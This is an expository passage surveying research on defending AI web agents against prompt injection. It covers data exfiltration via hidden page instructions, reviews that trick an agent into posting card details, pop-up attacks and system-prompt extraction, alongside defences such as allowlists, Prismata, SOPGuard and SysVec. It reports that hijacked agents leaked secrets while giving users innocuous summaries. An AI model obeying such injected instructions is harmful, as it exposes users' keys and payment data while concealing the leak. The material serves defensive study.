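Some injections will get past a detector and make the model follow them. What the attacker gains then depends on what data the agent holds and where the agent can send it. Developers can limit both with ordinary software that applies fixed rules, which the wording of a page cannot change.

### Requests the user never sees

Egress is the security term for data leaving a system. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Silent Egress* by recording the requests that reached a server they controlled. Their agent ran on Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and could fetch pages and send web requests. Its context contained sensitive data such as an API key.

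In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page. The software fetched the page and copied its title, metadata, text and links into the context. One of these four parts contained an instruction to send the sensitive data to the attacker's server. The agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and sent the data all at once or in pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

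A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 120 runs with harmless pages, none did. The position of the instruction made little difference. When the agent opened the page directly and sent all the data at once, the attack worked every time with the instruction in the title, text or links, and 96.7% of the time with it in the metadata. Splitting the data across requests made each one less revealing, but the share of runs that reached the server fell from 99% to 77%.

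In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent gave the user an ordinary, harmless-looking summary, so a safety check limited to the agent's answers would have missed the leak.

Lan and colleagues use two main measures:

- P(egress) is the share of runs in which the attacker's server received at least one request.
- Leak@k is the share of runs in which at least one of the first k requests contained sensitive data, even a fragment.

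The 88.1% is a P(egress) figure, so it counts requests that may have carried nothing secret. Leak@1 averages about 61% over the same 480 runs. The gap comes almost entirely from the runs that split the data, for which the paper reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, because the first three requests include the first one, so either a figure or the stated definition is wrong.

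### Persuading the model or blocking the request

The researchers then tested defences on one combination, in which the page's text contained the instruction and the agent sent the data all at once. Each row of the table represents 30 runs. An allowlist names the only sites the agent may send requests to.

| Defence | Agent tried to send a request | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
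| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

The warning told the model to treat web content as data and take instructions only from the user. It reduced successes from 30 to 20 in 30 runs, which is more than chance would explain. Adding delimiters to the warning reduced them to 17, but that further drop is too small to distinguish from chance. Delimiters alone changed nothing, although the system prompt explained that everything inside them was untrusted. This is direct evidence against marking page content as a defence, at least for a small model.

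Zero successes in 30 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. This uncertainty matters less than usual for the allowlist, because the agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs and a fixed rule blocked it each time. Further attempts to reach the same address would also be blocked. The greater doubt is whether a real attacker would use such an address, since the researchers deliberately chose one clearly outside their list of four permitted domains.

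The filter for suspicious addresses also suited the test, because it blocked addresses containing certain words, and the paper's example of a collection address contains one of them.

The results for the last two filters are hard to explain, because these filters inspect requests that the agent has already decided to send and so shouldn't affect how often it tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter checks for it, but they don't describe how information about the filter would reach the model. They also suggest that the word filter acted in only 23.3% of runs because the model sometimes reworded the secret. If so, the reworded secrets should have reached the attacker in many of the other 23 runs, but none did. The zeros for these two filters are therefore poor evidence that such filters work.

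Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they made the attack easy by using a minimal system prompt and placing the secret in plain view. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because the injected instructions were simple. Both points are fair, so the rate for other agents could be higher or lower than 88.1%. They tested only one model, and recent commercial models resist injections far more often. The advantage of blocking requests is more likely to carry over to other agents, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds.

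### When the attacker can read a permitted site

An allowlist protects data only if the attacker can't receive it on any listed site. A company whose agent uses a few internal services can keep the list short. A shopping agent has to reach whichever shop the user chooses, so if an attacker owns that shop, the list must include the attacker's site.

An attacker can also obtain data through an honest shop's site. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order a well-reviewed bow tie. An attacker plants a review instructing the agent to reply with the user's card details. The allowlist permits the reply because it goes to the shop's own domain, and the attacker reads it on the product page. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can pass data through flaws in permitted sites.

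To block the reply but allow the purchase, the harness needs a rule about actions, which is hard to write for a web agent. A bank's software might have a "send payment" command with a fixed meaning, but a web agent's command is usually "click element 101", which could buy the tie, post the reply or reset a password. The harness can work out what a click does only from the page, which contains the attacker's text. The same injection that misleads the agent can also mislead a model that reads the whole page to decide which clicks are safe.

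Prismata, the defence that Villa and colleagues built, gives the deciding model very little to read. A web page is a tree in which each element sits inside a larger one, so every button has a path leading down to it from the top of the page. Prismata works in four steps:

1. For each button, link and field, a model sees only the user's task and the path to that element, and decides whether the task requires it. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision.
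2. A model works down the tree and labels each part by who wrote it: the site's developer, a user, a seller on the site or an outside party such as an advertiser. It labels each part before seeing what is inside. Once a heading such as "Reviews" shows that user content follows, everything below inherits that label.
3. Another model sees only the user's task and decides which kinds of content the agent needs. Cancelling a subscription, for example, doesn't require reviews.
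4. Ordinary software removes unneeded content from what the agent sees, makes other outside content read-only, and rejects any action that the labels don't allow.

The first two steps each set a limit on an element, and the stricter limit applies:

permission(element) = min(permission from the task, permission from authorship)

An attacker therefore has to defeat both checks by placing text on the path to the target element, where no earlier heading or other cue shows who wrote it. Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 pages to see how often this is possible and found 90,408 pieces of outside content. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) contained something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 (0.1%) also had no cue above them. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, and only 15 were of the dangerous kind. Language models labelled the content, so these counts include any labelling errors they made.

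The cues include ARIA labels, such as a developer's "Customer Reviews" label on a section. This hidden text helps the defender here, but Prismata relies on the developer being honest, so it would offer little protection in the EIA experiment, where the attacker controlled the site's code.

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, with an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacks were three kinds of pop-up designed to make the agent click.

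| Condition | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Prismata | Task completed, no defence | Task completed, Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Pop-up offering a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Pop-up announcing that the task is done | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Pop-up overriding the task | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |

Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The test counted interactions with the planted content rather than leaks, and pop-ups are a favourable case for the defence because few tasks require one. Prismata also stopped every attack designed to adapt to it, but that test covered only 20 tasks for each kind of pop-up. In a separate benchmark, whose attacks included changing the user's email address, the undefended agent fell for only one attack in 21, so a defence had almost no room to improve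 the result.

With Prismata and no attack, the agent completed 3.3 percentage points fewer tasks, losing about one in nine of those it would otherwise have finished. Prismata also makes many extra calls to models. For a set of 20 tasks, the total time spent on calls rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, although some calls can run at the same time. The cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused its labels for similar pages.

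Prismata doesn't evaluate content that the task needs. If the user wants the best-reviewed tie, the agent must read the reviews, and a fake review can still sway its choice. Prismata also doesn't cover instructions in screenshots.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Prismata controls which parts of a page the agent can use. A complementary approach tracks where data came from, because an agent can get around the browser's same-origin policy by reading text on one site and typing it into another.

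Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often this happens. The user first asked the agent to do something with private information on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy. The agent then visited an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms that contained an injected instruction to disclose the information. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted, so paraphrases and partial leaks didn't count.

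BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, had high violation rates even with GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested in it. With hand-written instructions, the rate ranged from 3% to 42% on the Reddit pages, depending on the type of private data, and from 81% to 100% on Google Forms. An attacker can own a whole Google form but controls only a post or comment on Reddit, which may partly explain the difference. Many allowlists would also permit Google Forms.

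The researchers tested ChatGPT Atlas by hand, running each pair of sites three times. The published counts add up to 99 violations in 150 runs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had shown that Atlas could carry data between sites, but not how easily a hostile page could make it do so. These results suggest that it was fairly easy.

To prevent such transfers, Wang, Chen and colleagues added a system called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It attaches an origin label to everything the agent reads from a page. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data it used, and the new text inherits their labels. Before the agent types text x into page w, SOPGuard compares the labels, O(x), with the page's own origin, o(w). It stops and asks the user if

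there is an origin o in O(x) such that o ≠ o(w)

For example, an average calculated from bank transactions keeps the bank's label. If the agent tries to enter it on Reddit, the user sees a warning that names both sites, and can then approve or refuse the entry.

A simpler system could give each new text the labels of everything the agent had read so far. It would never miss a transfer, but after the agent visited the bank, it would raise an alarm about every comment the agent wrote elsewhere. Asking the model to identify the sources avoids most of these alarms but makes the defence depend on the model's judgement. In a test with data from two to ten sites, GPT-5.4's labels overlapped with the correct ones by at least 95.5% on average, while GPT-5.4 mini did less well.

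SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero throughout the main benchmark. Adaptive attacks that also tried to mislead the labelling raised the rate slightly. Task scores on four benchmarks rose or fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, and tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. On the same pages, existing detectors either missed many injections or raised many false alarms.

The count of zero violations depends partly on the definition of a violation, which excludes transfers that the user approves. The benchmark didn't test how real users would respond to the warnings. People often have good reasons to move information between sites, such as sending a friend a delivery address, so they could come to approve transfers out of habit, as with a detector's false alarms.

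### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

The surest way to prevent a secret from leaking from an agent's context is to keep it out of the context. Like OWASP, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to store secrets in system prompts and to enforce critical rules outside the model, with fixed checks. They also advise against relying solely on another language model for important decisions.

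This is often practical for passwords and keys. The agent buying the gift card doesn't need the operator's key to a payment service. The model can output a payment request, and the harness can add the key when it contacts the service. The harness could also enter the user's password on a login page, provided that it checks the site's address itself and doesn't let the model control where the password goes.

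Developers can move access rules out of the system prompt in the same way. If a bank's system prompt states a transfer limit, an attacker may learn the limit and may also persuade the model to ignore it. A check on the bank's server enforces the limit without either risk. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues mention a case from 2023 in which a car dealership's chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. A minimum price in the dealership's ordinary software would have blocked the offer regardless of the chatbot's reply.

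A model can't disclose information it never received. Withholding information is a limited defence, though, because the model needs a description of its role, the names of its tools and much of the user's personal information to do its work.

### Warnings and filters for the prompt itself

Developers can protect the instructions that have to stay by asking the model to protect them or by checking its replies for them. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared three such defences in their SPE-LLM evaluation framework. The first added a safety instruction to the system prompt, and the second placed such instructions both before and after the prompt. The third was a filter that replaced a reply with a refusal if it contained the whole prompt or a long enough run of its words.

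The trial covered five models, three collections of system prompts and three styles of attack. The attacker was a user chatting with the model. An attack succeeded if the reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the system prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across all the collections and attacks.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Instructions before and after | Filter |
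|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon 3 | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 1–7% |
| Gemma 2 | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

In Das and colleagues' tests, a simple instruction stopped every attack on the two GPT models. This is a much better result than Zheng and colleagues obtained, probably because their automated attacker kept trying, whereas Das and colleagues used fixed requests written before the defences were in place. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current technology can't keep a prompt secret.

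The instructions did little to protect Gemma 2. However, the paper's references for this model are to TxGemma, a version developed for research on medical treatments, so the result may not apply to the ordinary model. The figures for the single instruction also look odd because, on each model and collection, all three attacks have exactly the same success rate, in several cases to the hundredth of a percentage point. Three different attacks would be unlikely to match this closely 15 times, so the researchers may have measured only one.

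The filter was the most consistent defence. Its worst result (32%) came from a collection of very short prompts, which contain few long runs of words for the filter to match. The filter also can't detect a faithful paraphrase, which may be all a competitor needs. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2025) describes a more flexible method that uses a statistical test to detect leakage in a reply, then generates a new reply using a dummy prompt.

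### Replacing the prompt with internal signals

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, remove the prompt's text from the context. They argue that training can't entirely remove the risk of leaks, because a model must be able to repeat parts of its context to summarise or quote. Their method, SysVec, gives the model its instructions in a form it can't repeat.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. Adding a fixed list of numbers, or vector, between two layers can change how the model behaves. If x is the user's message, the model normally receives the system prompt s followed by x. With SysVec it receives only x, and the software adds a vector v after layer ℓ:

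output = later layers(earlier layers(x) + αv)

α sets the strength of the effect. To find v, the researchers collected the model's answers to 800 questions, both with and without the system prompt. They then adjusted v until the model, running without the prompt, favoured the answers it would have given with the prompt. This took about 27 minutes on one high-end processor.

The trial used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the leaked prompts of five custom GPTs. GPT-4o rated how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt, from 1 to 10, and how well the models' answers followed the prompt.

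| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Extracted text's similarity to the prompt | How well answers followed the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt as text | 5.68 | 7.35 |
| SysVec | 2.94 | 7.32 |
| No prompt | Not measured | 3.49 |

The vector guided the model almost as well as the text did. Under the most successful attack on Llama 3, similarity fell from 8.43 to 3.56. The remaining similarity is hard to interpret because a figure is missing from the last row. A chatbot that plays a Stoic philosopher reveals something about its instructions in every answer, so a score of about 3 may reflect what anyone could learn by talking to it.

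SysVec protects the wording of a prompt much better than its function, because an attacker can copy the behaviour the prompt produces without reading it. The researchers tested this on Llama 2, assuming that the attacker had the same model and could see the probabilities behind its answers. After 5,000 requests, the attacker's imitation of SysVec's vector scored 6.89 for following the prompt, compared with 7.80 for the real vector. When the researchers converted the imitation back into text, that text scored only 3.35.

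The method also has practical drawbacks. The operator needs access to the model's internal layers, which model providers don't normally give their customers. Any change to the instructions requires more training, which took about 15 minutes in one test. The operator can add urgent changes as ordinary text, but that text can leak.

A bigger uncertainty for web agents is whether a vector can carry precise details. The five prompts that Cao, Li and colleagues tested described characters and tutors, such as a game master and a writing adviser. None was a web agent's prompt, which lists actions that the model must name exactly, in a format the harness accepts. Related methods keep some form of prompt but make it useless to a reader. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues) replaces the original prompt with a proxy, and *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues,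 2025) obscures it while keeping it useful to the model.

### Which defences cover typed text

Only the SOPGuard trial directly measured private data that an agent wrote into pages. The other entries in the table follow from how the defences work.

| Defence | System prompt typed into a hostile site's form | Data from a bank's site typed into another site |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Stopped only if the agent can't visit the site at all | Stopped only if the agent can't visit the other site |
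| Prismata | Not stopped if the field seems to belong to the task | Not stopped if the field seems to belong to the task |
| SOPGuard | Not stopped | Stopped unless the user approves |
| Filter on replies | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| SysVec | Wording mostly protected | Not stopped |
| Leaving the data out of the context | Stopped for whatever the operator leaves out | Possible only if the task doesn't need the data |

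SOPGuard has this gap because it labels only text read from web pages. The system prompt and the user's request have no origin label, so O(x) is empty and the check finds no conflict. An operator could probably close the gap by giving the system prompt a label that matches no website. The model would still have to recognise a paraphrase of the prompt as derived from it, and nobody appears to have tested this.

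The filter that Das and colleagues tested checks only the model's replies to the user. A harness could run the same check on everything the agent types, which would catch a system prompt copied word for word. The harness would need a separate rule for the user's data, because an agent filling in a checkout form is supposed to type the user's address.

Over-inclusive forms are the hardest case for all of these defences. With the returns form in GapLeak, for example, the agent finds the extra details in the user's account with the same shop. The data never leaves the shop's origin, so SOPGuard detects no transfer. The shop's developer wrote the form and the user asked the agent to complete it, so there is no basis for Prismata to block the fields. If the agent needs the order number, the operator can't block its access to the account either.
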